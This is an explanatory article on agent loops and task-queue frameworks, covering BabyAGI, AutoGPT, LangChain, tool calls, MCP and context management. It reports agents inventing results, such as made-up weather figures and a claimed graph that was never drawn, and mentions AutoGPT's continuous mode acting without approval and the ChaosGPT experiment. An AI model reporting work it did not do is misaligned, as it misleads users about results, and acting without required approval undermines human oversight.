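# Agent Loops and Task-Queue Frameworks for Language Model Planning

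## What does it mean for a language model to prompt itself in a loop?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. On its own it cannot open a file, run a command or find out whether its last suggestion worked. Programmers get around this limit with an ordinary program that calls the model, carries out the action specified in its output, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. This program is called an agent loop, and the model and the loop together make up an agent. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. BabyAGI and AutoGPT, two open-source programs that made the idea popular in 2023, did too.

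The model writes text that a program copies into the next prompt, and that text can include instructions for later steps. The phrase "prompts itself" is a little loose, because the program does the prompting.

The loop is usually the core of a larger body of software that also includes prompts, tools, stored memory and records of plans. This software is called the scaffold, though many sources from 2026 call it a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the spread of the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of posts from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The terms are still unsettled, and some researchers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that then executes it. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that a running agent keeps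 rebuilding the assembled part, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

### Why the prompt has to carry everything

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. Training fixes the network's weights and ordinary use does not change them, so two calls with the same context have the same range of likely outputs, whatever happened before either of them. The second call can build on a good idea from the first only if the second prompt contains the text of that idea.

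Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A developer can insert replies that Claude never wrote, and the model continues from them as it would from real ones. Anthropic now also offers, in beta, threads in which its own servers store the conversation. Each request then sends only the new messages, although the model still needs the earlier text.

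A model's context window also limits how much text can go back in. The window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the output.

### The minimal loop

*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, turns a loop close to the following pseudocode into a working agent of about 60 lines.

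```
history = [instructions, goal]
repeat at most 50 times:
    prompt = join(history)                  # build the prompt
    output = call_model(prompt)             # call the model
    action = parse(output)                  # find the action it names
    if action == "finish": stop             # test for stopping
    result = run(action)                    # carry the action out
    history = history + [output, result]    # append what happened
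```

Suppose the goal is "One test in this project fails. Find out why and fix it." The instructions explain how to write a command and state that the word "finish" ends the run.

On the first turn, the prompt holds only the instructions and the goal. The model writes that it will start with the test suite, then writes the command to run it. The program runs the command and gets back an error report showing that a test failed. The test expected the average of an empty list to be 0, but the function divided by the list's length and crashed. The program adds the model's text and the report to the history.

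The second prompt is the first plus those two items. The model's continuation names the faulty line and gives a command that rewrites it so that an empty list returns 0, and reruns the tests. All twelve tests pass, and the program appends that result. On the third turn, the prompt contains everything from the first two turns, the model's continuation is "finish", and the program stops.

The network was identical in all three calls, and only the prompt changed. If the program had skipped the last line of the loop, the second call would have received the first prompt again, and the model would most likely have produced the same command.

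Working agents add more code to each of these lines. In the simplest version, the program searches the model's output for a command in an agreed format. Many models can instead produce a tool call, which is structured output that asks the surrounding program to run a function. In an example from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the output names the function `shell` and supplies the command `cat README.md`, and the program returns the file's contents with the same identification number as the call. Errors are usually added to the history too. When a command runs too long or the output contains no readable action, Lieret and colleagues append the error message so that the model can respond to it in the next call.

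It is hard to know when a loop should stop. Codex ends its loop when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool, but the model can write that message before the task is done. Many scaffolds therefore cap the number of turns, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as common, or run a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified fifty reusable loop designs from a public catalogue and found that 70 percent relied mainly on deterministic checks or fixed rules, such as a comparison with a known correct output, and 22 percent relied mainly on a model as judge.

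The other practical problem is that the prompt keeps getting longer. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the prompt on turn *n* contains about *nk* tokens, and the program has sent about *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 1,000 tokens per turn, a run of 100 turns ends with a prompt of 100,000 tokens and has sent about 5 million. Bolin acknowledges the same quadratic growth in Codex. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, because the server can reuse its earlier work when a new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one.

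Caching does not enlarge the context window, so a scaffold also needs context management, the rules for shortening or storing old history so that the prompt still fits. Codex replaces the history with a smaller substitute once the token count passes a threshold. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow after every tool result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by this function, as a system that gives the model the useful context at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. If shortening removes a detail, later calls cannot use it unless the scaffold kept a copy elsewhere.

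### Who decides the next step

Not every program that calls a model repeatedly is an agent. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process and the use of tools. A workflow for fixing the failing test would always run the tests, send the error report to the model with a request for a corrected function, insert the answer into the file and run the tests again. The model would write the correction but have no influence on the order of steps. In the loop above, the program doesn't mention tests. They ran first because the model's output called for them, and it could just as easily have called for reading the documentation or searching for recent changes.

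Anthropic advises using the simpler arrangement where it suffices. A workflow is more predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks. An agent suits problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance, but it costs more, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

Some designs fall between these two. A task queue is an ordered list of pending tasks kept outside the model, and the loop takes the next task from it. In BabyAGI, the best-known early example, the program fixed the cycle of taking a task, carrying it out and reordering the list, while the model wrote the tasks. ReAct, a widely used prompting method, leaves more to the model by having it alternate between written reasoning and actions.

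Loops like this are older than language models. Macedo points to the sense-plan-act cycle in robotics, the observe-orient-decide-act loop of decision theory, and autonomic computing, which studies computer systems that manage themselves. The standard cycle in autonomic computing is to monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with all four steps drawing on shared knowledge. Engineers separated this cycle from the parts it managed so that they could design the two independently. An agent loop offers a similar convenience, since a developer can replace the model without changing the loop. However, the older cycles include a planning step and the minimal agent loop does not, so any planning its agent does has to happen somewhere else.

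### Where a plan can be held

Planning means choosing and ordering actions by their expected consequences before taking them. This is close to the definition that Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) give in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, where they stress that planning requires predicting what different actions will do in different situations. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describes planning as prediction plus search. A function γ predicts the state *s*′ = γ(*s*, *a*) that follows when an actor takes action *a* in state *s*, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted end state satisfies the goal.

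Plans in this sense are rarely complete. Ghallab and colleagues describe a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who arranges the long flight in advance but leaves lunch at Milan airport undecided. The traveller then has to revise the plan when a delay in Hong Kong causes a missed final connection. A plan can also come from someone other than the actor. People can write plans by hand, and a workflow is in effect a plan that a programmer wrote before the run began.

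By this definition, an agent can complete the minimal loop without planning. In the example, the model may have produced the command to run the tests simply because debugging sessions in its training data tend to begin that way, or it may have worked out the whole sequence (run, read, repair, run again) before writing anything. The visible actions would be the same, so telling the two cases apart requires looking for the plan, which an agent can hold in three places.

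**The network's activations** are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each token. Latent planning takes place in these activations and never appears as text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looks for two signs of it: the activations encode a token that comes only later in the output, and that encoding influences the tokens leading up to it. The scaffold cannot read such a plan. The plan also doesn't persist between calls, so the next call has to derive it again from the text in the prompt.

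A **chain of thought** is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer or action. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write long chains of thought. It can write a plan, find a flaw in it and write a better one within a single call. Whether the plan outlasts the call depends on the scaffold. Codex sends the model's encrypted reasoning back with the next request, along with a plain-text summary, and OpenAI's servers decrypt the reasoning.

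A loop can keep **a record outside the model**, such as a file, a to-do list or a task queue. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool named `update_plan` for revising a list of tasks. A stored record can survive a shortened history or a crash. The "Ralph loop", an extreme design that Macedo describes, sends the same prompt every time with a fresh context and keeps everything the agent has achieved so far in files. People can read and correct such a record, and the program can act on it, for instance by continuing the run while tasks remain open. But a plan on disk affects the model only once its text enters a prompt.

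An explicit plan exists as text, either in the chain of thought or in an outside record. These categories overlap somewhat, since a model can write a plan in its reasoning, save it to a file and receive it again ten turns later. Codex makes them harder to separate. When it shortens a long history, the replacement includes an encrypted item that users cannot read, even though it is outside the model. According to Bolin, this item "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation.

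### Benchmarks and ablations

Most experiments that test whether any of these plans improves an agent's work use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its code change passes a set of tests that the model never receives. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each task has its own isolated environment and automatic tests.

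Lieret and colleagues report that their simple design scores up to 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, only a few points below highly optimized agents. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which is evidence that they were in its training data. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorization, but this matters less when researchers compare two scaffolds around the same model, because both benefit from the same memorized material.

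An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system while holding the rest fixed, so it tests a narrower question than a comparison of whole systems. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified in which a package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. This is good evidence that the package helped, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible. An ablation would remove them one at a time. Even then, removing a planning step usually also removes some model calls and prompt text, so the experimenter has to check whether the plan or the extra computation made the difference.

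## How did BabyAGI and AutoGPT turn a goal into ranked tasks, and why did they stall?

BabyAGI and AutoGPT both appeared in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are agent loops that start from a goal in ordinary language. BabyAGI keeps a queue of tasks outside the model, while AutoGPT has the model write out its plan again on every turn.

AutoGPT's GitHub repository dates from 16 March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, posted his "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" on Twitter on 28 March. Fortune (2023) reported that he had been trying to build a company run entirely by GPT-4, and realized only after sharing the prototype that it worked better as an agent for tasks. A friend nicknamed it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence (AGI). GPT-4 wrote the article describing the system, working from the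 code, according to a note preserved in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*.

The BabyAGI repository followed on 3 April, according to Ecosyste.ms. It contained a pared-down script of 140 lines, 105 of them working code. Nakajima (2023) wrote in *babyagi* that the name was not meant to imply that the program was AGI.

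### BabyAGI's three calls

Nakajima described the idea to Fast Company Middle East as two copies of ChatGPT, a task manager and a task doer, that would keep working after the user pressed "Go". The actual script makes three calls per cycle. The user supplies an objective and a first task, usually a request for a to-do list. Each cycle, the program takes the task at the front of the queue and makes the calls below. The details come from LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds BabyAGI with LangChain's own library and includes the full prompts.

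| Call | What enters the prompt | What the prompt requests | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | The objective, the names of up to five completed tasks, and the current task | Perform the task | Free text, which the program treats as the result |
| Task creation | The objective, the latest result, the task behind it, and the names of waiting tasks | New tasks that do not overlap with the waiting ones | One task per line, which the program adds to the queue |
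| Prioritization | The objective, the names of all waiting tasks, and the next task number | Tidy and reorder the list without removing anything | A numbered list, which replaces the queue |

BabyAGI's documentation describes an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritization agent. All three are calls to the same model and differ only in their prompts.

After the execution call, the program stores the result in a vector database. The database keeps each text with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search computes an embedding for the query and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to it. Nakajima used Pinecone, a commercial vector database, and LangChain's version uses a free one that runs on the user's computer.

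BabyAGI makes little use of this memory. Before each execution call, the program searches the database for the five results closest to the objective, regardless of what the current task needs. It then passes on only the names of the tasks that produced those results. hskimim (2023), in *[오픈 소스 공부] babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*, a Korean walk-through of a later version of the code, also points out that the search returns tasks and not their results. The text of a result therefore reaches only one later prompt, that of the task creation call right after it. After that, the result can affect the run only through the tasks written in that call.

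BabyAGI's prioritization call ranks the tasks by having the model rewrite a numbered list. Each task has only a name and a number, which records where the model put it. An ordinary scheduling program would attach something it can sort by, such as a score, an estimated cost, a deadline or a list of prerequisites. LangChain's prompt doesn't define priority beyond telling the model to consider the team's ultimate objective. The later prompt that hskimim describes adds that prerequisites and more essential tasks should come first. That may well improve the order, but the program still has no record of which task depends on which, so it would accept a list that puts publishing a report before writing it.

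The program also accepts any line of the reply that it can parse. It splits each line at the first period, takes the text before the period as the task's number and the text after it as the name, and skips lines with no period. The prompt includes an instruction not to remove tasks, but no code compares the new list with the old one, so a task stays in the queue only as long as the model keeps copying it into each new list.

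### One goal through three cycles

LangChain's guide includes a run of three cycles with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco that day.

The first task is to make a to-do list. The model replies with four steps: check the day's temperature range, gather temperature data, analyze the data to create a report, and publish the report. The program stores this text and passes it to the task creation call. After prioritization, the queue has five tasks in this order: gather the expected temperature range, collect data on precipitation, create the report, check current conditions, and publish the report. The order is already wrong because the report comes before the check of current conditions.

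In the second cycle, the program starts the temperature task. The prompt contains the objective, the task and the name of the one completed task, "Make a todo list". The model replies that it has gathered the data and that the forecast is a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. LangChain had not connected a search tool or any other source of weather data, so the model made these numbers up. The creation call then adds five more tasks, such as researching historical weather patterns and comparing the day's range with the historical average. The prioritization call moves the check of current conditions to the front, which fixes the earlier mistake, and publishing is now last of the nine tasks.

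The third task is to check current conditions. The prompt contains the names of the two completed tasks but not the figures 55 and 68. The model reports 65 degrees and clear skies, with an expected range of 60 to 70, which contradicts the previous cycle's result. The run then stops at its limit of three cycles, after nine calls to the model, without producing a weather report. In the same guide, LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks", and Fortune noted that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses.

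A search tool solves only part of the problem. In LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools*, the execution call becomes a small ReAct loop that can search the web. In the first cycle, the loop searches for the current weather and gets back a high of 67 degrees and winds of 10 to 15 miles per hour, but its final answer only describes what a weather report should include. The program keeps only that final answer, so the second cycle repeats the search. This time the answer includes the temperature, the wind and the state of the sky, which is enough for a short weather report.

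The program continues anyway, and its queue grows from nine tasks to eighteen, including separate tasks for adding data from local meteorologists, local weather stations and satellite images. In the third cycle, it searches for the current weather again.

### Why the queue may never empty

BabyAGI has no test for whether the work so far meets the objective. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a JavaScript version, says the loop stops when the queue is empty or it reaches a maximum number of cycles. The earlier Python code in LangChain's guide keeps checking an empty queue until it reaches the cycle limit, if the user has set one. Nakajima describes an infinite loop, and his repository warns that running it continuously can lead to high usage of OpenAI's paid service.

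Whether the queue empties depends on how many tasks the creation call adds. Suppose each completed task leads to *k* new ones on average. Every cycle removes one task and adds *k*, so a queue that starts with *L*₀ tasks has this expected length after *n* cycles:

*L*(*n*) = *L*₀ + *n*(*k* − 1)

If the program starts with one task and *k* = 3, then after ten cycles it has completed ten tasks and made 30 model calls, but 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 tasks are still waiting. LangChain's first run fits the formula with *k* = 5, since its printed task lists contain one, five and nine tasks. In the run with a search tool, the first cycle added nine tasks and the second added ten.

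If *k* is below 1, the queue eventually empties. The original *L*₀ tasks lead to *L*₀*k* more, which lead to *L*₀*k*² more, and so on. The expected total is

*L*₀(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *L*₀/(1 − *k*)

Ten starting tasks therefore become 20 in all if *k* = 0.5, and 100 if *k* = 0.9. At *k* = 1 the sum is infinite. A particular run can still end when *k* is 1 or more if the first few tasks happen to produce no others.

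The creation prompt tends to keep *k* high because it requests new tasks in every cycle without mentioning that none may be needed. hskimim expected the number of new tasks to fall over time because they must not overlap with waiting ones, but thought this would take many cycles and recommended setting a limit. The rule against overlap covers only waiting tasks. The prompt includes the task that has just finished but no list of earlier ones, so old work can easily return to the queue.

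A growing queue also delays the tasks that matter most. In the run with a search tool, the task of submitting the report was eighth in the queue after the first cycle and eighteenth after the second.

In the longest run that LangChain printed, which lasted ten cycles and also used a search tool, the queue eventually got shorter, but not because the agent was closer to finishing. The first result was already a short weather report: sunny, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity. The queue then grew to twelve tasks, stayed there for two more cycles and shrank to six. Most of the lists break off mid-sentence in the last entry, probably because the model's reply had reached its maximum length, and any later tasks would have been lost from the queue. Other tasks disappeared from the middle of the list. One to research the past week's average humidity was gone after the fourth cycle, before the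 agent had worked on it, and a version covering the past month appeared a cycle later.

The agent also retained little from earlier cycles in the same run. In the fifth cycle, it looked up the past month's average wind speed and got 3.2 meters per second. In the tenth, it carried out an identically worded task and got 2.7. Either the creation call had written the task again or the prioritization call had changed "week" to "month" in a similar one. Neither call's prompt indicated that the task was already done.

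Nakajima changed this part of the design in BabyCatAGI, a later version of about 300 lines. According to E2B's catalogue of agents, the task creation call runs only once, and the program then works through the list. This makes *k* zero after the opening plan, so a plan with eight tasks ends after eight. However, the agent cannot add a task when a search turns up something unexpected. When a task depends on earlier ones, the program pulls in their results, and at the end it combines the results into a summary report.

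Another variant, BabyBeeAGI, instead put more of the task management into one complex prompt. E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion* reports more comprehensive analysis, but also slower processing and occasional errors.

### AutoGPT's plan on every turn

AutoGPT works without a task queue. Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes an opening call in which GPT-4 turns the user's request into a role and five goals. A request for a vegan chocolate recipe, for example, produced an agent named RecipeGPT. The program adds the role and goals to a system message, a set of standing instructions included in every prompt.

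Weng (2023), in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, reproduces the rest of AutoGPT's system message. The message lists 20 commands, including searching the web, writing files, running Python code, starting other GPT agents and sending a tweet. It states that short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately. It also instructs the model to criticize itself constantly and complete tasks in as few steps as possible.

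Each reply must follow a fixed format, with a set of thoughts and one command. The table paraphrases a first reply from *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer stevenic ran AutoGPT's prompt through GPT-4 by hand and gave it the goal of writing a short story about flowers.

| Field | Content of the first reply |
|---|---|
| Text | The task is to write a short story about flowers |
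| Reasoning | The user assigned it and presumably wants something original and coherent |
| Plan | Seven steps: research flowers, generate ideas, choose one and outline it, write a draft, edit it, make a cover image, tweet the result to the user |
| Criticism | Avoid plagiarism, clichés and too much complexity |
| Speak | A short summary for the user |
| Command | Search Google for types of flowers and their meanings |

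The program then carries out the command, saves the result and prompts the model for the next command. Like BabyAGI's queue, the plan is a ranking only in a loose sense, because it is ordered text with no costs or dependencies. The program doesn't act on the plan, which can influence later turns only because the program copies old replies into new prompts. In this run, that was enough to keep the plan going. In its second reply, the model repeated the plan without the finished research step and said it was generating ideas because that step came next.

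Even so, progress was slow. After the web search, the model started one agent to come up with story ideas and had another rate them. It still had not written any of the story when it requested a command to evaluate a program that would pick the highest-rated idea.

stevenic also found faults in how the program handled its records. It appeared to insert every reply into the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the conversation history. It also didn't pass earlier results to a newly started agent, so the agent generating ideas would not have received the flower meanings unless the model happened to copy them into its instructions. stevenic concluded that these extra agents were unnecessary, because the model could have made the same decisions in the main call, and reported that removing them cut the number of model calls by about half. Removing the reasoning field caused problems,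 while the value of the criticism field remained unclear. This was one developer's informal test, so it is weaker evidence than an ablation with scored tasks.

By default, AutoGPT pauses for approval after each action. The user types `y` to authorize one command or `y -N` to authorize the next *N*. The loop ends when the model issues a task-completion command or the user interrupts it. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's own guide from April 2023, describes a continuous mode that skips approval but advises against using it because the agent might "run forever" or do things the user would not have allowed. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the best-known experiment with AutoGPT was ChaosGPT, an agent assigned the goal of destroying humanity.

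### How small errors add up

A longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If a task needs *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

An agent succeeds much more often if it catches and repairs its errors. If it repairs 80 percent of them, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent, and the success rate over 20 steps rises to 0.99²⁰ = 82 percent. The search software company Jina AI wrote that AutoGPT took an average of 50 steps for a small task. Over 50 steps, the success rate is about 8 percent without repairs and 60 percent with them.

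Neither system was well equipped to catch errors. BabyAGI marks a task as complete whatever the result. In one of LangChain's runs without tools, the model's result for a task to check the current temperature was only a statement that it would check an online weather service, and the program moved on to the next task. In AutoGPT, the model fills in the criticism field before the command runs, so the criticism can't take the command's outcome into account. The next prompt includes the outcome, which gives the model a chance to change course, but Weng observed that models at the time struggled to adjust their plans after unexpected errors.

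These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If 5 percent of runs fail at every step and the other 95 percent go perfectly, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time on average, and so does the whole task. At the other extreme, if every 20-step run contains exactly one error, the average per step is again 95 percent, but no run succeeds. The reliability of the whole task therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as on the reliability of single steps. In an agent loop, errors probably cluster, because a mistake that enters the prompt can cause errors in every later call.

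The calculation also overstates the effect of errors by treating every step as essential, when many aren't. Failing to compare San Francisco's weather with a historical average, for example, wouldn't have harmed the report. But an 80 percent repair rate may be optimistic for a model that checks its own work, since the misunderstanding that caused an error can also affect the check. An outside test, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, is less likely to be affected by the same misunderstanding.

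### Faults of the models and faults of the design

One way to separate design faults from model faults is to imagine a much better model receiving the same prompts. A failure that would still occur is a fault of the design. This judgment is based on code and a few demonstration runs, most of them about the weather in one city, so it's less certain than an experiment would be.

By this standard, leaving earlier results out of BabyAGI's prompts was a design fault, because a model cannot use a forecast it isn't given. Small context windows were part of the reason for leaving them out. The code that hskimim examined kept the prompt and reply together within 4,000 tokens, so a long run could not have included everything. But the weather results were mostly a sentence or two each, and five of them would have fitted easily. AutoGPT had more elaborate storage, which its developers later simplified.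 According to AutoGPT's documentation, changes to the memory system made Pinecone and three other databases incompatible, and the project removed support for them.

Repetition also comes mainly from the design, since the creation prompt has no list of finished work. The developers of AgentGPT, a similar agent, tried to fix the problem outside the model by adding a vector database to filter out repetitive tasks, according to the *v.0.7.0-beta* release notes.

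The failure to stop is less clear-cut. A better model could have returned no new tasks once a weather report existed, and the program would have accepted that. But the creation prompt includes an instruction to create new tasks, and the prioritization prompt includes one not to remove old tasks. The model would have had to ignore the first to stop the queue from growing and the second to clear it.

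Invented results came from both missing tools and a weak model. The original BabyAGI could not look anything up. A better model would have replied that it had no access to weather data, which would have been more honest but still left the user without a report. The search tool reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the ten-cycle run, the agent had no drawing tool, yet it reported for one task that the forecast "can be seen in the graph created".

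Formatting errors were more clearly a weakness of the models. Weng noted that models sometimes broke the required format or refused to follow an instruction, so much of AutoGPT's code dealt with parsing their output. Tool calls have since made formatting errors much less of a problem. Weng also listed limited context windows and weak long-term planning as common problems of agents at the time.

Both programs were expensive to run. Jina AI estimated that an AutoGPT step using GPT-4's full window of 8,000 tokens cost $0.288, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. This estimate is high because early steps don't fill the window, but users did run up bills of that order. Analytics India Magazine quoted one who was disappointed to have wasted $10, and Significant Gravitas warned that the program was "quite expensive to run". The cost depended on both GPT-4's price per token and the number of calls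 each program was designed to make. BabyAGI used two of every three calls just to manage its task list.

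## What do LangChain, plugins and stored memory add to the loop?

LangChain is an open-source library of ready-made code for connecting a language model to prompts, tools and stored memory. It isn't a planner, and it doesn't rank tasks unless a developer builds that in. The San Francisco weather runs included ranked tasks only because LangChain's guide reproduced BabyAGI's prioritization prompt.

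LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, a list of optional add-ons from November 2026, has 22 entries, including retries, summaries and call limits. One gives the agent a to-do list, but the model fills it in, and an agent can run without this add-on.

### From "Action" lines to tool calls

LangChain's first agents relied on matching text. The prompt listed the available tools and told the model to write a tool's name after the word "Action" and its input on the next line. A request to search a shop for headphones looked like this:

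```
Action: search_products
Action Input: wireless headphones
```

The program looked for the two labels, ran the function and added the result under a third label, "Observation". It also had to stop the model at that third label, because otherwise the model would make up the result. The format broke easily. If the model wrote "Action: I will search for headphones", the program had nothing to run because no tool had that name.

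Newer agents use structured tool calls. The developer gives each tool a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. In this example, the schema would require one argument called `query` that contains text. LangChain's *Agents* includes the same search as a structured call. In JSON, a common format for structured data, it looks like this:

```
{"name": "search_products",
 "id": "call_abc123",
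 "args": {"query": "wireless headphones"}}
```

The program can check this call against the schema before running it. If `query` is missing, the program can return an error, and the model can correct the call on the next turn. Some model providers also restrict the model's choice of tokens so that the output always fits the schema. A call that fits the schema can still be wrong, for example by searching for the wrong product.

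The ID is useful when the model requests several tools at once. These calls can finish out of order, as Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, so a program that matched results to calls by order of arrival could pair them wrongly.

### LangGraph, create_agent and Deep Agents

LangGraph, the company's lower-level library, represents an agent as a graph. LangChain's *Graph API* describes three parts. The state is data that every step can use, such as the conversation so far. Nodes are functions that take the state and return updates to it. Edges determine which node runs next and can be fixed or depend on the state.

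The minimal agent loop has two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs tools. A conditional edge leads from the model node to the tools node if the model's reply contains a tool call, and ends the run if it doesn't. A fixed edge leads from the tools node back to the model node.

Each item in the state has a reducer, a rule for combining a new value with the old one. By default, the new value replaces the old one. Suppose the message list contains the goal and a node returns an error report. The default reducer keeps only the report, so the agent loses its history on every turn unless the developer sets a reducer that joins the lists.

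A developer can also write a plan into the graph. Fixed edges produce a workflow, and conditional edges let the model's output affect the order of steps. In LangGraph, BabyAGI would be a ring of three nodes for execution, task creation and prioritization, with the task list in the shared state. The ranking would still come from the prompt in the prioritization node.

Most developers can build the loop without drawing a graph by giving the `create_agent` function a model, a list of tools and a system prompt. Deep Agents, a larger package built on `create_agent`, adds file storage, summarization, a to-do list tool and subagents, which are separate agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. LangChain has described it as a "general purpose version of Claude Code".

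Developers customize `create_agent` with middleware, which is code that runs before or after a step of the loop. One piece pauses the run so that a person can approve a tool call, such as sending an email. Another retries a failed tool call, by default up to two more times with a growing delay. A third handles refusals, which model providers report as successful responses. Without it, a run can end as if the agent had finished the job.

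Step limits are a cruder control, since they cap the cost of a run but don't check whether the agent has met its goal. LangChain sets the default for `create_agent` at 9,999 steps and recommends a lower limit for agents in real use. Because LangGraph counts the model node and the tools node as separate steps, the default allows roughly 5,000 model calls. If each turn added 1,000 tokens, the prompt would reach 5 million tokens by then, so a run without context management would overflow its context window long before reaching the limit. Joshi's own scaffold stops after about 100 steps, where each step includes a model call and the tool runs that follow.

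### Plugins, function calling and the Model Context Protocol

A tool call is useful only if a program can carry it out. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced three interfaces that each standardized a different part of carrying out tool calls.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced **ChatGPT plugins**, which standardized how companies connected their services to ChatGPT. Each company published a short description of its service and a machine-readable specification of the service's web interface. ChatGPT added the descriptions to the prompt, and when the model output a request for a service, OpenAI's software sent it. OpenAI replaced plugins in 2024 with custom versions of ChatGPT.

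OpenAI then added **function calling** to its developer interface in June 2023. It standardized how schemas and structured tool calls pass between the model and the developer's program. Other companies adopted similar formats, but the details varied, and developers still had to write code to connect each function to an outside service.

Anthropic released the **Model Context Protocol** (MCP) in November 2024 to standardize that last connection. An MCP server is a small program that gives access to a service such as a database. A scaffold that supports MCP gets a list of tools from the server and adds their schemas to the prompt. When the model calls one of these tools, the scaffold forwards the call to the server and adds the result to the history.

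A shared protocol like MCP mainly reduces the number of connections developers have to write. Linking 10 scaffolds to 20 services one by one takes 200 pieces of connecting code, but only 30 with a shared protocol, because each scaffold and each service needs just one. Anthropic later donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, scaffolds now usually provide tools such as web search and the proof checker Lean through MCP.

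Tools change what a plan can achieve because a planner can only choose among the actions it has. Without a source of weather data, no ordering of BabyAGI's tasks could have produced a real forecast. Tools also let an agent delay decisions until it has the facts. In LangChain's shopping example, the user asks for the most popular wireless headphones and whether they are in stock. The first call returns a list with the WH-1000XM5 at the top, and the second finds ten units of that product in stock. The model could not have written the second call in advance because the product's name came from the first.

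Each tool's schema takes up space in the prompt, and LangChain warns that too many tools can overload the context and cause more errors. One remedy is to load tools on demand. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that searches for MCP tools only when it needs them. Bui also reports that in an early version, tools that connected after the first model call worked but were missing from the prompt until someone refreshed it by hand.

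### What memory puts back into the prompt

An agent's memory is the code that selects which earlier text goes into the next prompt. The simplest method is to send all of it every turn, but the total number of input tokens then grows quadratically with the number of turns. If each of 50 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the run sends 1,000 × (50 × 51)/2 = 1,275,000 input tokens, even though the conversation is only 50,000 tokens long.

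Fixed instructions add to this total. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts Claude Code's system prompt at 4,100 tokens and its tool schemas at 8,700. Sending both 50 times would add 640,000 tokens. Codex's 11,400 tokens would add 570,000, and a scaffold with one command-line tool and no system prompt would add 12,000.

The table compares full history with three ways of shortening it over the same 50 turns, using made-up but plausible settings. It leaves out the fixed instructions.

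| Method | Setting | Input tokens | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Send everything | 1,275,000 | Nothing, until the window is full |
| Eliding old tool output | Tool output is 800 of each turn's 1,000 tokens, and only the ten latest outputs stay | 619,000 | The exact contents of older files and reports |
| Summarizing | At 20,000 tokens, a 2,000-token summary replaces the history | About 560,000, including the calls that write the summaries | Any detail that the summary omits |
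| Retrieval by embedding | Send the last five turns, plus 2,500 tokens of stored passages from turn 6 onward | About 350,000 | Older text that the search doesn't find |

**Eliding** means replacing an old tool result with a short placeholder. Coding agents can often do without the old result because they can read the file or run the test again, and after an edit the old copy is out of date anyway. LangChain offers middleware that by default clears older tool results once a conversation passes 100,000 tokens, a threshold the 50-turn run would not reach.

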